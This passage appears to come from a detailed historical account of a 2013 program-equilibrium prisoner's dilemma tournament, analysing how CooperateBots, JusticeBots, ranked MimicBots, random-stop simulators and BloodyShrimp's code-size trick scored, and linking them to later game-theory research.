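One of these entrants had read the comments on Mennen's announcement before choosing a strategy. Most commenters were discussing how to bring about mutual cooperation, and few how to exploit others. The entrant guessed that programs designed for mutual cooperation would cooperate with a CooperateBot but might fail to cooperate with each other. Another member objected that people designing programs to exploit others were unlikely to have discussed them in public.

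Another entrant, Illano, had tested the idea by simulating the tournament in Python with many of the strategies from the thread, leaving out those that relied on an unexplained function to predict the opponent perfectly. Many of the strategies checked whether their opponent cooperated with a CooperateBot, and a real CooperateBot ranked fairly high, losing points mainly to random programs and DefectBots. Illano also thought that sophisticated programs would be less likely to exploit it, since they would have to cooperate with CooperateBots to trick simpler programs that used this test. Illano had two other reasons for entering a CooperateBot: it would serve as a baseline for judging the other entries, and Illano didn't know Scheme well enough to translate the more complex Python programs in the time available.

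The CooperateBots surprised some other entrants. Before the deadline, one entrant had publicly advised people to write MimicBots and doubted that anyone was mad enough to submit a CooperateBot. Quinn was irritated to find three, and at first called the people who submitted them trolls. Other commenters replied that people enter contests for many reasons, and that predicting this was part of the task. One thought Mennen should have included a CooperateBot and a DefectBot from the start and told everyone.

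The people who entered CooperateBots correctly expected many opponents to cooperate with them, and about 13 of the 20 did. But a CooperateBot would have needed 19 of them to cooperate to beat Quinn's average of 37.08.

### What each act of cooperation earned

The table applies the scoring formula to the repeat means, assuming that Quinn's and selbram's programs cooperated as often in the repeat runs as in the original one.

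| Program | Times it cooperated | Opponents who cooperated, on average | Repeat mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CooperateBots | 20 | 13.0 | 26.1 |
| Quinn | 3 | 10.0 | 37.1 |
| selbram | 0 | 8.1 | 36.2 |

The CooperateBots gave up 20 points by always cooperating. To recover those points, they needed ten more opponents to cooperate with them than with selbram's program, but only about five more did.

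Quinn's three acts of cooperation did much better. The program lost 3 points by cooperating but gained 4 because two more opponents cooperated with it than with selbram's. A CooperateBot cooperated 17 more times than Quinn's program, but only three more opponents cooperated with it. It therefore lost 17 points and gained 6, which accounts for the 11-point difference between their averages.

The return was so uneven because many opponents never checked how the other program would treat them. A random program cooperates equally often with everybody. A JusticeBot checks only how its opponent treats a CooperateBot, so Quinn's program could get it to cooperate by cooperating with CooperateBots, then safely defect against it. To gain from the other 17 acts of cooperation, a CooperateBot would have needed at least nine more cooperating opponents than Quinn's program had.

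Comparing Quinn's program with selbram's does not isolate the effect of cooperating with CooperateBots, because the two programs differed in other ways. HonoreDB's program cooperated with selbram's but timed out against Quinn's. Since Quinn's program still had two more cooperating opponents than selbram's, about three others must have cooperated with Quinn's and not with selbram's. The advantage was also too small to show reliably in a single run. In July, Quinn's program had eight cooperating opponents and selbram's had seven, so Quinn's gained 2 points but gave up 3 to get them, and finished a point behind.

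### JusticeBot and the price of exploiting a CooperateBot

Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBots to pass the JusticeBots' test. Defecting against a real CooperateBot earns one more point than cooperating, but the CooperateBot's code can look exactly the same in a JusticeBot's simulation. A program that exploits CooperateBots will therefore usually fail the test and lose the JusticeBot's cooperation.

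The better choice depends on the number of CooperateBots, c, and JusticeBots, j, in the field. A program that cooperates with every CooperateBot loses c points but passes the JusticeBots' test. If it also cooperates with JusticeBots, its score against each of them rises from 1 to 2, for a total gain of j points, so cooperating with CooperateBots is better only if j is greater than c. If it defects against JusticeBots, as Quinn's did, its score against each rises from 1 to 3, for a total gain of 2j points, so cooperating with CooperateBots is better if j is greater than c/2.

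A program gained twice as much by deceiving a JusticeBot's test as by cooperating with the JusticeBot in return. With three CooperateBots in the field, a program needed at least four JusticeBots to come out ahead if it cooperated with them, but only two if it deceived them.

nshepperd had to make this choice. An early version of nshepperd's program cooperated only if the opponent would cooperate in return and would defect against a DefectBot. A CooperateBot fails the second condition, so the program would have exploited it. nshepperd removed the condition because it would have made every JusticeBot defect, and called this a bad idea after seeing three CooperateBots in the results. Another forum member planned a program but never entered it, and left the question of what to do about CooperateBots undecided in the draft.

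Most programs cooperated with the CooperateBots, whether or not their authors intended it. Each CooperateBot had an average of 13 cooperating opponents. Two were the other CooperateBots, one was Quinn's program, and the random entries accounted for nearly two. The remaining eight came from a group of 13 other programs. BloodyShrimp, whose program also cooperated with CooperateBots, was surprised by how many entries ran simple tests like the one in Mennen's sample program.

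Mowshowitz nevertheless thought it "utterly insane" to cooperate with a CooperateBot in this tournament. He could see a case for it in a contest of many rounds, because CooperateBots would quickly die out. Cooperating with one would then sacrifice almost no points and could serve as a signal to other programs. But opponents would know this too, he added, and should test each other with something less trivial. The JusticeBot's test has this weakness. Any program can pass it by giving up a few points if CooperateBots are rare, but if they are common, passing sacrifices many points, even for programs that would have cooperated with the JusticeBot.

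Caspar Oesterheld, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University who works on program equilibrium, discussed the same problem in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). He was not sure that cooperating with a CooperateBot is a mistake. He imagined a player who chooses at random from a series of programs. The first is a CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third checks how its opponent treats the second, and so on. A program that meets the CooperateBot may be in a simulation run by one of the other programs, so it has a reason to cooperate.

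Filan objected that people do write bad programs for these contests, and that a good program should exploit them. He wanted a program to defect if its opponent would cooperate anyway, and to cooperate if the opponent's cooperation depended on the program's own. Oesterheld agreed with the goal but thought it hard to achieve. In a repeated game, a player can defect once and see how the opponent reacts. In a one-shot game, the program has to work out what would follow from a move it may never make. An entrant can add special rules, such as defecting against any program that never reads its opponent's code, but Oesterheld found such rules unsatisfying as a general solution.

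For a tournament, however, Oesterheld recommended mostly exploiting CooperateBots. He guessed that about 30% of entries in such contests do nothing useful, and that very few belong to an elaborate scheme like the one he had described. If a program could tell who wrote its opponent, he would be much more suspicious of a CooperateBot from an expert on program equilibrium than of one from a beginner.

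In 2013 the three CooperateBots and four random entries, a third of the field, ignored their opponents' code, which supports his guess about the quality of entries. But entrants didn't need an elaborate scheme to test how an opponent would play against a CooperateBot, because Mennen's announcement included a working JusticeBot. That sample probably made such tests more common. In the repeat runs, Quinn's program did slightly better by cooperating with the CooperateBots than selbram's did by defecting against them. With one more CooperateBot in the field, though, the 4 points Quinn's program gained would only have offset the points it lost by cooperating with them.

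### What wubbles announced and what Watson Ladd entered

Before the deadline, wubbles posted a comment telling the other entrants about a JusticeBot that wubbles had already submitted (*All of wubbles's Comments + Replies*). wubbles admitted that somebody could write a program that cooperates with CooperateBots and defects against the JusticeBot, but kept the source code secret to make that harder. Secrecy helps because an entrant who doesn't know which CooperateBot the JusticeBot uses for its test has to cooperate with any program that might be that CooperateBot.

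The announcement gave everyone a reason to cooperate with CooperateBots. Yudkowsky jokingly replied that common sense required defecting against CooperateBot to punish it for cooperating with DefectBot.

According to a later reply, wubbles had really submitted the opposite program, which defected only if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. Swapping the C and the D at the end of Mennen's sample entry produces such a program. If an entrant had believed the announcement and submitted a program that cooperated with CooperateBots to pass the test, and then with the supposed JusticeBot, that program would have scored 0 against wubbles's program and given it 3 points.

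The entry was almost certainly Watson Ladd's. In another comment, wubbles gave their first name as Watson and said the username came from their initials, and Ladd is the only Watson on Mennen's list of entrants.

It is less certain that Ladd's program was the opposite of a JusticeBot. Quinn had hoped to trick some programs by cooperating with CooperateBots, and named Ladd's as an example. That trick works on a JusticeBot, but its opposite would have defected. Another commenter, Sniffnoy, who had gone through the entries and written notes on them, described an unfinished program that would have defected against CooperateBots. Sniffnoy expected Ladd's program to defect against this unfinished one, as a JusticeBot would have, but the opposite of a JusticeBot would have cooperated. Both comments therefore contradict the reply, unless Quinn and Sniffnoy were relying on the announcement instead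 of the code.

The record of who cooperated with selbram's program doesn't settle the matter. One of the five programs that would have cooperated with any DefectBot remains unidentified. It could be the opposite of a JusticeBot, which would cooperate with a DefectBot because a DefectBot doesn't cooperate with CooperateBot. But another entrant admitted submitting a simple program that cooperated with a DefectBot and defected against itself. That program could equally be the unidentified one, and it can't be the opposite of a JusticeBot, which cooperates with itself.

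Ladd's average of 28.53 in the repeat runs is consistent with both versions. A JusticeBot would have cooperated with the 13 or so opponents that cooperated with CooperateBots, and would have needed about 11 opponents to cooperate with it to reach that score. Ten cooperated with Quinn's program, which also passed the CooperateBot test. The opposite program would have cooperated with only about six opponents and needed about seven to cooperate with it. Eight cooperated with selbram's program, which failed the test.

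## NateBot and the programs that copied a predicted move

The JusticeBot in Mennen's announcement predicts how an opponent would treat a CooperateBot. A program like Quinn's can pass that test and still defect against the JusticeBot. An entrant could prevent this by simulating the opponent against the entrant's own program and copying the result. The opponent would then earn 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Several people in the discussion before the deadline wanted to write such a program, but they first had to find a way to make it stop running.

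### Two programs that simulate each other

Two programs of this kind would never finish a game against each other, because each copy has to wait for a move from the copy it is simulating. After ten seconds, Mennen would have stopped both programs and given each 0 points, one less than if both had defected.

One forum member posted, and then withdrew, a program that simulated its opponent repeatedly until 9.5 seconds had passed. The program checked the clock only between simulations, and against a copy of itself the first simulation would never have ended. A timer in a separate thread would have solved that problem, but the program would still have needed a move to play when the timer ran out. Two copies would defect against each other if that move were defection, while a slow opponent could exploit the program if it were cooperation. For example, Quinn's program waited nine seconds and then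 defected, so it would have earned 3 points against a program that gave up after eight seconds and cooperated.

Another member suggested a different use of the clock, in which a program that found nine seconds already gone could treat this as a sign that it was deep inside a chain of simulations, and cooperate. Each program above it would predict cooperation, up to the outermost one, whose clock had started at zero and which could safely defect. Somebody replied that a program cannot detect whether it is in the real game or a simulation, and that the contest would be easy if it could. The plan also fails when both players use it, since both outermost programs would defect.

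Nate Soares, whose username was So8res, entered the program NateBot. Before the deadline he explained that a copying program's chain of simulations must end in cooperation, and that each program in the chain must simulate the opponent against a version of itself one step closer to that end. He stressed that this is different from cooperating whenever time runs short, which he called suicide. In such a chain, if the opponent exploits the final cooperation, the program one level up copies that defection, and so on up to the real game.

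### So8res's ranks

So8res called his design a MimicBot and gave each version a rank. Let M₀ be a CooperateBot, and write X(Y) for the move that program X makes against program Y. The ranks are then:

M₀(X) = C

Mₙ(X) = X(Mₙ₋₁) for n = 1, 2, 3, …

A program of rank n, Mₙ, plays whatever its opponent would play against the program of rank n − 1. M₁ is JusticeBot, so M₂ plays whatever its opponent would play against JusticeBot.

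Any two ranks cooperate with each other. When Mᵢ plays Mⱼ and i is at least 1, its move is Mⱼ(Mᵢ₋₁), so the two ranks now add up to one less than before. Each further simulation lowers the sum by one again. The chain must therefore stop, and it can only stop when a program of rank 0 has to move. That program cooperates, and every program above it copies the move. For ranks 3 and 5 the chain is:

M₃(M₅) = M₅(M₂) = M₂(M₄) = M₄(M₁) = M₁(M₃) = M₃(M₀) = M₀(M₂) = C

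The number of simulations is about twice the lower of the two ranks, or six in this example. If M₀ were a DefectBot, then by the same argument, all ranks would defect against each other.

### What it takes to exploit a rank

A program X exploits Mₙ if X defects while Mₙ cooperates. Since Mₙ copies X's move against Mₙ₋₁, this happens exactly when X cooperates with Mₙ₋₁ and defects against Mₙ. The table gives all four cases.

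| X's move against Mₙ₋₁, which Mₙ copies | X's move against Mₙ | X's score against Mₙ | Mₙ's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 2 | 2 |
| C | D | 3 | 0 |
| D | C | 0 | 3 |
| D | D | 1 | 1 |

An exploiter therefore has to know the rank exactly. So8res described an exploiter, X, that cooperates with every rank below some number and defects from that number up. If X guesses wrong and the number is higher than the MimicBot's rank, both programs cooperate, and if it is lower, both defect.

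So8res at first thought that entrants had to keep their ranks secret. Another forum member pointed out that this was unnecessary, even if the code contained the rank as a plain number. When X plays M₁₀, it reads the number 10 in the real game and 9 in the simulation. It would also read 9 in a real game against M₉, and it has to respond to the same code in the same way, so its author has to decide in advance which number to defect against. So8res agreed and corrected his comment.

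Quinn's choice about CooperateBots and JusticeBots (ranks 0 and 1) comes up again at every higher rank. If the field contains *a* programs of rank *n* − 1 and *b* programs of rank *n*, X should defect against rank *n* − 1 only if *a* is more than twice *b*.

If entrants draw their ranks at random from a wide range, the expected numbers a and b are equal, and cooperating with every rank is best. If they choose the ranks themselves, some will be more popular. With three programs of rank 10 and one of rank 11, X would gain 3 points by defecting against rank 10 and lose only 2. So8res noted that people are bad at picking random numbers and suggested having the program draw its rank with `(+ 3 (random 1000))`. But the submitted file could then differ in length from the copies it generated, and BloodyShrimp's program checked for such differences.

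That expression uses 3 because So8res recommended a rank of at least 3. He expected many entrants to exploit CooperateBots, if there were any, and the JusticeBot that wubbles had announced. A program that defects against M₀ and M₁ but cooperates with M₂ will get cooperation from M₃, which tests only how it treats M₂. A MimicBot of rank 1 or 2 would have defected against it. So8res also thought that some opponents might need several levels of simulation to recognise a MimicBot, and that others might wrongly classify a program as exploitable if it returned a move too quickly.

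He suggested a version that passes its starting time down the chain and presents a CooperateBot after a certain amount of time, so it doesn't need a counter.

### A quine that counts down

To run these simulations, a MimicBot of rank 10 has to generate the code of a MimicBot of rank 9. So8res called a program that does this a degrading quine, because each copy is slightly weaker than the one that made it. A short entry built on his plan looks like this:

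```scheme
(lambda (x)
  (letrec ((counter 10)
           (template '...)
           (fill
            (lambda (code)
              (cond ((pair? code)
                     (cons (fill (car code)) (fill (cdr code))))
                    ((not (number? code)) code)
                    ((= (+ code 1) 0) (- counter 1))
                    ((= (+ code 1) -2) (list 'quote template))
                    (else code)))))
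    (if (= counter 0)
        'C
        ((eval x) (fill template)))))
```

The entrant first writes the program with an empty template, marked here by three dots. The entrant then copies the whole program into the template, using negative odd numbers, which So8res called holes, in place of the parts that have to vary. In this example, −1 replaces the counter's value, 10, and −3 replaces the template.

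When the program runs, `fill` copies the template and fills its holes. It replaces −1 with the counter minus one, which is 9, and −3 with the template itself, with a quotation mark in front and its holes still empty. The result is the same program with 9 in place of 10, and it can generate the version with 8 in the same way. The program runs its opponent on this code and returns the opponent's move. A copy with the counter at 0 cooperates.

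The template marks the places to fill in with two odd numbers, −1 and −3. It also contains the code of `fill`, so if that code included −3, `fill` would insert the template there too. The program therefore adds 1 to each number and compares the result with 0 and −2. These are even, so neither is a marker, and −1 and −3 appear in the template only where there is something to fill in.

The program above has no protection against slow opponents. So8res advised entrants to run the simulation in a thread and stop it if it took too long. High ranks made the time limit more important. If two MimicBots each draw a rank between 3 and 1,002, the lower rank averages about 336, which means about 670 nested simulations.

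### solipsist's random stop

solipsist proposed a MimicBot that needs no counter. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent on its own exact source code and returns the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. It can only end in cooperation, and all the levels above copy that.

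If an opponent cooperates with probability r, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)r. By the scoring formula, the opponent earns on average

1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)r) − r = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)r

If ε is less than 1/2, this grows with r, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. It then gets 2 points, compared with 1 + 2ε for always defecting. The condition matches the general rule for Mennen's payoffs, that cooperating is worthwhile if it raises the other player's probability of cooperating by more than 1/2. Here it raises that probability from ε to 1.

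Let E be the average number of programs in the chain when the program plays a copy of itself. The chain always has a first program, and with probability 1 − ε that program starts another chain of the same average length. So E = 1 + (1 − ε)E, which gives E = 1/ε. A larger ε saves time but loses more points to defectors, as the next table shows.

| ε | Average length of the chain in self-play | A DefectBot's score against the program | The program's score against a DefectBot |
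|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

So8res suggested a change that would remove the loss to DefectBots. The program would always run two levels of simulation before it could stop at random. It would then always defect against a DefectBot, because the outermost program would never skip its simulation. The disadvantage is that the program would have to keep track of its level, so its copies would no longer be identical.

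solipsist noticed that the program's code doesn't contain the symbol D. It can return D only by getting it from an opponent, which might help other programs prove that it would never defect against a cooperator. But solipsist also described an "IncrediblyInnocentBot" that would get around such a check. It would contain no D either, but it would run its opponent against a few simple programs, keep any answer other than C, and return that answer later as its own move.

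### The same algorithm in the research literature

When solipsist asked whether anybody had written about such a program, another member answered that, as far as they knew, research on program equilibrium had not yet dealt with random strategies. Five years later, Oesterheld published the same algorithm in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) and called it εGroundedFairBot. The paper appeared online in November 2018 and in the 2019 volume of *Theory and Decision*. It cites a comment by Jessica Taylor about a closely related program, NicerBot, which uses a hypothetical oracle to find the probability that its opponent will cooperate and then cooperates with that probability. A reader who later added the reference to the tournament thread believed solipsist's comment was older than any of the sources Oesterheld had credited.

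Oesterheld wanted an equilibrium that did not require both players to submit identical code. Two εGroundedFairBots still cooperate if they have different variable names or values of ε, because each one's move depends only on the other's behaviour. He compared the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates on the first turn and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random stop corresponds to the first turn, and the simulated move corresponds to the opponent's previous move.

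His main result extends this comparison to other two-player games. Each strategy for the repeated game that reacts only to the opponent's last move has a corresponding program. With probability ε, the program plays the strategy's opening move. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and reacts to the simulated move as the strategy would. Oesterheld proved that the program inherits properties of the strategy, including how far an opponent can exploit it.

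For example, with Mennen's payoffs, an εGroundedFairBot gets 1 − ε against a DefectBot, which gets 1 + 2ε, a difference of 3ε. In a repeated game, tit for tat falls 3 points behind a constant defector on the first turn, and the gap stays at 3 after that. If every turn has a probability ε of being the last, a match lasts 1/ε turns on average, and 3 points spread over 1/ε turns is again 3ε per turn.

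*A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives a five-line Python version of the program and mentions long running times as its weakness. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld agreed that a chain of about 1/ε simulations was wasteful when all of them did the same thing. He suggested that a clever compiler could recognise two such programs, draw the length of the chain at random, and work out the result without running the simulations. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) shows that an εGroundedFairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate in equilibrium.

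### More players and longer memories

An εGroundedFairBot can start only one simulation per run, since otherwise the simulations would multiply faster than they ended. This is a problem in games with three players, where a program would normally simulate both of the others. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* solves this problem and also covers games in which players have private information that they may choose to reveal.

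*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example where simulating one randomly chosen player is not enough. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 points and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 points from player 2 or player 3 and give them to the other. If everybody cooperates, each player gets 6 points.

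If player 2 alone defects, it gets 11. A penalty from player 1 lowers this to 8, which is still better than cooperating. Player 2's score falls to 5 only if player 3 also defects. Player 1 therefore has to punish the right player, and player 3 has to join in. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and predicts a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 is defecting unprovoked or punishing player 3.

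Cooper and colleagues' solution gives every program the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If there are none, it plays its opening move. Otherwise it removes one or more numbers from the front of the list and simulates all the programs, including itself, with the shortened list. All the simulations use the same list, so they stop at the same number. The count is the turn number in an imaginary repeated game, and a program can consider every earlier turn. It could, for example, defect forever after a single defection, which an εGroundedFairBot can't do.

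With a shared list, these programs can reach almost every outcome that programs can reach by comparing code. Any possible combination of payoffs is stable if each player gets more than the others could hold it to by punishing it. In Mennen's game, a player can always get at least 1 point by defecting, so any combination that gives both players more than 1 point is stable, including many unequal ones. For example, one program could always cooperate and average 1.2 points, while the other cooperated 60% of the time and averaged 2.4. Oesterheld told Filan that he had mixed feelings about results like this, because they show that many bad outcomes are stable too.

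The programs depend on sharing a value of ε and a list of random numbers. If they use different values of ε, the simulations still end, but they no longer match a repeated game exactly. Without a shared list, each program has to pass its own random numbers to its simulations. Two programs simulating the same third player may then predict different moves, so one punishes while the other cooperates. A player can exploit this by defecting only rarely. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation alone can't reach every outcome in this case, and they leave open exactly which ones it can reach.

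They do get a full result for games where each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on one player's move. Their three-player example is such a game, and the scoring formula shows that the 2013 prisoner's dilemma is too.

Researchers usually start by excluding programs that run forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines the game for a set of programs that all halt against one another. Mennen had to score whatever people sent in, so his tournament treated an endless simulation as a possible result with its own payoff.

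### A program that defects against every rank

After the 2013 contest, a forum member objected that So8res's ranked programs were not really MimicBots. Mₙ simulates its opponent against Mₙ₋₁, a different program, rather than against Mₙ. The commenter thought "higher-order justicebot" would be a better name.

The objection matters when an opponent defects against CooperateBots and against any program that defects against it. The commenter's example was PrudentBot, which makes its decisions by searching for proofs. Call such an opponent X:

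- X defects against M₀, because M₀ is a CooperateBot.
- M₁ copies that move and defects against X, so X defects against M₁.
- M₂ copies X's move against M₁ and defects, so X defects against M₂.

The same step applies at every rank, so X and Mₙ defect against each other however large n is. X doesn't have to search for proofs. It could be a program that simulates its opponent's move against it and copies the result, with an added exception to exploit CooperateBots. Against Mₙ, the counter goes down with each simulation, so the simulations end at M₀, where the exception applies. If M₀ is disguised, as in the program above, where the last copy keeps its full length, X would have to recognise it as a CooperateBot.

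X loses many points this way. In a field with one program of each rank from 0 to 10, X would score 3 against M₀ and 1 against each of the others, for a total of 13. A program that cooperated with all of them would score 22. If X exploited M₀ but cooperated with every other rank, it would score 21, because M₁ would defect and leave it with nothing, but the remaining nine would cooperate. Another commenter made this point about PrudentBot, which would have to accept a bad result against one rank to get cooperation from all the higher ones. So8res's advice to choose a rank of 3 or more relied on opponents accepting such a result.

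solipsist's program doesn't have the same problem, because it simulates the opponent against itself. If X copies it, the chain can end only when solipsist's program stops at random and cooperates. That program isn't a CooperateBot, so the exception never applies, and both programs cooperate. The commenter described the difference with a substitution. Replace the simulation in solipsist's code with C, and the program always cooperates. Replace it with D, and the program almost always defects. An opponent can therefore see from the code that its own move decides the outcome.

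solipsist wanted to exploit CooperateBots as well, by checking for them before copying. So8res warned that two programs with this check might fail to cooperate if they simulated opponents against exact copies of themselves. When one program cooperated unconditionally to end the chain, the other could take it for a CooperateBot and defect. His remedy was to simulate the opponent against a plain MimicBot that had no such check.

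### How NateBot and Mimic-- scored

So8res's NateBot tied for seventh place with 33 points and came fifth in the repeat runs, with a mean of 32.93. A commenter on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* thought that much of NateBot's long code dealt with special cases that never came up. Billy's Mimic-- tied for twelfth with 27 points and came ninth in the repeat runs, with a mean of 29.62. In many programming languages, two minus signs after a variable subtract one from it, so the name may mean a MimicBot with a counter.

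A program that always made the same move as its opponent would score 20 plus the number of games in which both cooperated. If Mimic-- and NateBot were such programs, they averaged about 9.6 and 12.9 mutually cooperative games. NateBot may have reached its score in another way, such as by exploiting a few opponents, but 12.9 is almost exactly the number of opponents that cooperated with each CooperateBot, which averaged 26.1 points. On this reading, NateBot received as much cooperation as a CooperateBot and scored about 7 points more because it defected against the other seven opponents.

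So8res had argued that the winner would be whoever "best guesses the composition of the playing field". He expected careful programs and doubted that anyone would submit a CooperateBot. Mowshowitz later used So8res's long analysis as his main example of preparing for the wrong opponents.

The wrong forecast made MimicBots look better than they were. So8res knew that a MimicBot gives up a point whenever it cooperates with a CooperateBot, but he thought this would hardly ever happen. The field had three CooperateBots, so NateBot lost 3 points. Defecting against them would have raised its average to 35.9, ahead of Sy's and just behind selbram's, if no other results had changed. But NateBot could then have lost the cooperation of opponents that tested it with a CooperateBot. Mutual defection with three of them would have cancelled the gain.

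Even the best pure copying program could not have come first on average. Two of its 20 opponents, Quinn's and selbram's programs, would have defected. Copying one simulation of each of the four random programs would have added between 1.7 and 2 points in total. Even if the three CooperateBots and the other eleven programs had all cooperated with it, it would have averaged about 36 points, compared with Quinn's 37.08.

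## Programs built to exploit simulators, and programs that broke

BloodyShrimp also entered a MimicBot, but gave it a trick for exploiting other MimicBots. The program tied for fourth place in the original run and came fourth in the repeat runs, behind three programs that defected in about 80% or more of their games.

### A test for code that changes size

If a MimicBot draws its rank at random, as So8res had suggested, its copies contain a single number in place of the random draw. The code therefore shrinks once and then keeps the same number of symbols.

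BloodyShrimp explained in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* that the program stored the size of its opponent's code and checked whether that size changed. If it did, the program defected. Otherwise it played as a low-rank MimicBot.

Suppose that BloodyShrimp's program, B, has rank 2, and that its simulated copies are B₁ and B₀. Its opponent is a MimicBot, X, which draws its rank at random. X's copies X′, X″ and X‴ are shorter than X but all the same size. B's move is:

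B(X) = X(B₁) = B₁(X′) = D

B simulates X against B₁, which carries a record of X's size. X in turn simulates B₁ against X′. B₁ detects that the code has shrunk and defects, and X and B both copy that move. X's own move comes from a separate run:

X(B) = B(X′) = X′(B₁) = B₁(X″) = X″(B₀) = B₀(X‴) = C

Here the first code B receives is X′, so B₁ contains the size of X′. X″ is the same size, so the test detects no change, and the chain continues to B₀, which cooperates. X copies that move and gets nothing, while B gets 3 points. Unlike So8res's exploiter, B doesn't have to guess X's rank.

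B cooperates with a MimicBot whose submitted file already contains its rank as a plain number, such as M₉. All the versions of M₉ are the same size, so the test never finds a change:

B(M₉) = M₉(B₁) = B₁(M₈) = M₈(B₀) = B₀(M₇) = C

M₉(B) = B(M₈) = M₈(B₁) = B₁(M₇) = M₇(B₀) = B₀(M₆) = C

Each program gets 2 points. If an opponent's code changed size at every level, B₁ would detect a change in both runs and the two programs would defect against each other. BloodyShrimp was betting that most size-changing programs would change size only once, and acknowledged that the test had caused some mutual defections.

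BloodyShrimp had thought of the test in the first few days of the contest, but worried that it would too often lead the program to cooperate with a defector. So8res's advice on writing MimicBots eased that worry, because the test would be worthwhile if cautious readers drew their ranks at random, as So8res suggested. At the time, BloodyShrimp complained that So8res had given away key ideas and would make the field less varied, and suspected him of planning to exploit the people who followed his advice.

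### Where BloodyShrimp's points came from

BloodyShrimp had hoped for MimicBots, but few appeared. Apart from games against random programs, BloodyShrimp's program exploited only JusticeBots and other simple testing programs, which were more numerous than BloodyShrimp had expected.

The size test works on a JusticeBot, J, because J simulates its opponent against a CooperateBot, M₀, instead of a copy of itself:

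B(J) = J(B₁) = B₁(M₀) = D

J(B) = B(M₀) = M₀(B₁) = C

In the first run, B₁ carries J's size but receives the much shorter code of M₀, so it defects. In the second run, B has no earlier size to compare with M₀'s, so it copies M₀'s cooperation. J therefore cooperates while B defects, as in a game between a JusticeBot and Quinn's program.

BloodyShrimp's program cooperated with a defector only once in the original run, and that defector was a random program. If it also never cooperated with a program that failed, it scored at least 1 point in each of the other 19 games. Exploiting an opponent added 2 points to that, and mutual cooperation added 1. With *a* exploited opponents and *b* games of mutual cooperation, its score was:

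19 + 2a + b = 34

The program cooperated with all three CooperateBots, so it reached mutual cooperation with at least three opponents and exploited at most six. If it exploited six, it reached mutual cooperation only with the CooperateBots. If it exploited five, it also reached mutual cooperation with two others.

Leaving out the random programs, BloodyShrimp found that most of the mutual defections were with programs that defected because of specific features in the opponent's code, or that responded strangely to the results of their simulations. caa's program was of the second kind. If its opponent cooperated with a CooperateBot, it played whatever the opponent would play against a DefectBot. It therefore defected against programs that returned both cooperation and defection, and cooperated with programs that always cooperated. BloodyShrimp could see no reason for this rule, but caa's program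 averaged 31.06 points and came eighth in the repeat runs, one place above Mimic--.

Watson Ladd's entry was either a JusticeBot or its opposite. The opposite would have exploited BloodyShrimp's program, B, every time. It would have defected in the real game because B cooperates with a CooperateBot. But when B simulated it against B₁, the size test would have made B₁ defect against the CooperateBot, so the opposite would have cooperated. B would have copied that cooperation and scored nothing. BloodyShrimp reported no such loss, so Ladd's program was probably a JusticeBot.

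### Attacks on the simulation itself

A simulated program might also interfere with its simulator. Before the deadline, one forum member imagined a "PoltergeistBot" that would always defect, take over any program that tried to simulate it, and force that program to cooperate.

After the contest, nshepperd realised that Racket might have allowed something similar. If a user types programs into Racket's interactive window, as Mennen had considered doing, code run with `eval` can change definitions for the rest of the session. A simulated opponent could perhaps have redefined a basic word such as `if` and changed how the simulating program made its decision.

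Nobody seems to have tried redefining Scheme's syntax. Sniffnoy, who made notes on the entries, found none that did. Another member briefly looked for a way to force simulating programs to cooperate, but decided it required too much knowledge of Racket. The same member also tried and failed to use the random number generator's seed to store information between simulations.

One commenter had expected more entrants to write their own evaluators so that simulated opponents could not detect the simulation. This would have taken a lot of programming. nshepperd's program did replace eval for the opponents it simulated, and the replacement contained the tournament's best-known bug.

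### How nshepperd's program crashed

When Scheme's `eval` function runs code, it looks up the meaning of names such as `+` in a table called a namespace. A programmer can specify the namespace by writing `(eval x ns)` or use the default by writing `(eval x)`. Mennen had told entrants that the shorter form would work, and his sample JusticeBot used it.

nshepperd's replacement for eval should therefore have made the namespace optional, with the standard definitions as the default. It didn't, so the program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used `(eval x)`. This affected JusticeBots and many other programs that ran simulations, which were the opponents that nshepperd most needed to analyse.

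nshepperd had meant the program to win cooperation from So8res's ranked MimicBots. It was a variation on PrudentBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. nshepperd's program instead checked whether the opponent would cooperate if the program itself did. This may be why it needed its own version of eval. When an opponent tried to simulate nshepperd's program, the replacement could have returned C without running anything. Yudkowsky's proposed simulation function would have allowed the same thing.

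The crash didn't always lose points. A JusticeBot tested nshepperd's program against a CooperateBot, whose code doesn't contain eval, so the program cooperated as intended and passed the test. In the real game, the JusticeBot cooperated and nshepperd's program crashed, but the program still earned 2 points, the same as for cooperating. Against an opponent that defected, it got 0 points instead of the 1 it could have earned by defecting.

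nshepperd's program averaged 26.55 points. If ten opponents cooperated with it, as with Quinn's program, then by the scoring formula it must have cooperated or crashed in about 13 games. The CooperateBots and random programs could account for about five of these, leaving up to eight crashes. A rule to defect whenever a simulation failed could then have gained a point for each crash and raised its average to about 34.5, level with BloodyShrimp's, if its opponents had not reacted differently.

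nshepperd also regretted removing the condition that would have made the program exploit CooperateBots. Restoring it would have gained 3 points from the three in the field. But even with the bug, the program got 2 points from each JusticeBot that cooperated and would have got none from one that defected. With two JusticeBots in the field, the condition would have lost more than it gained.

Mennen apologised for the confusion over eval. He had tried to warn entrants about bugs, but his own tests had not been thorough enough to find this one. nshepperd doubted that a working version would have won, and suggested that organisers of future contests publish the match-running code in advance so that entrants could test their programs with it.

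### HonoreDB's shortened program
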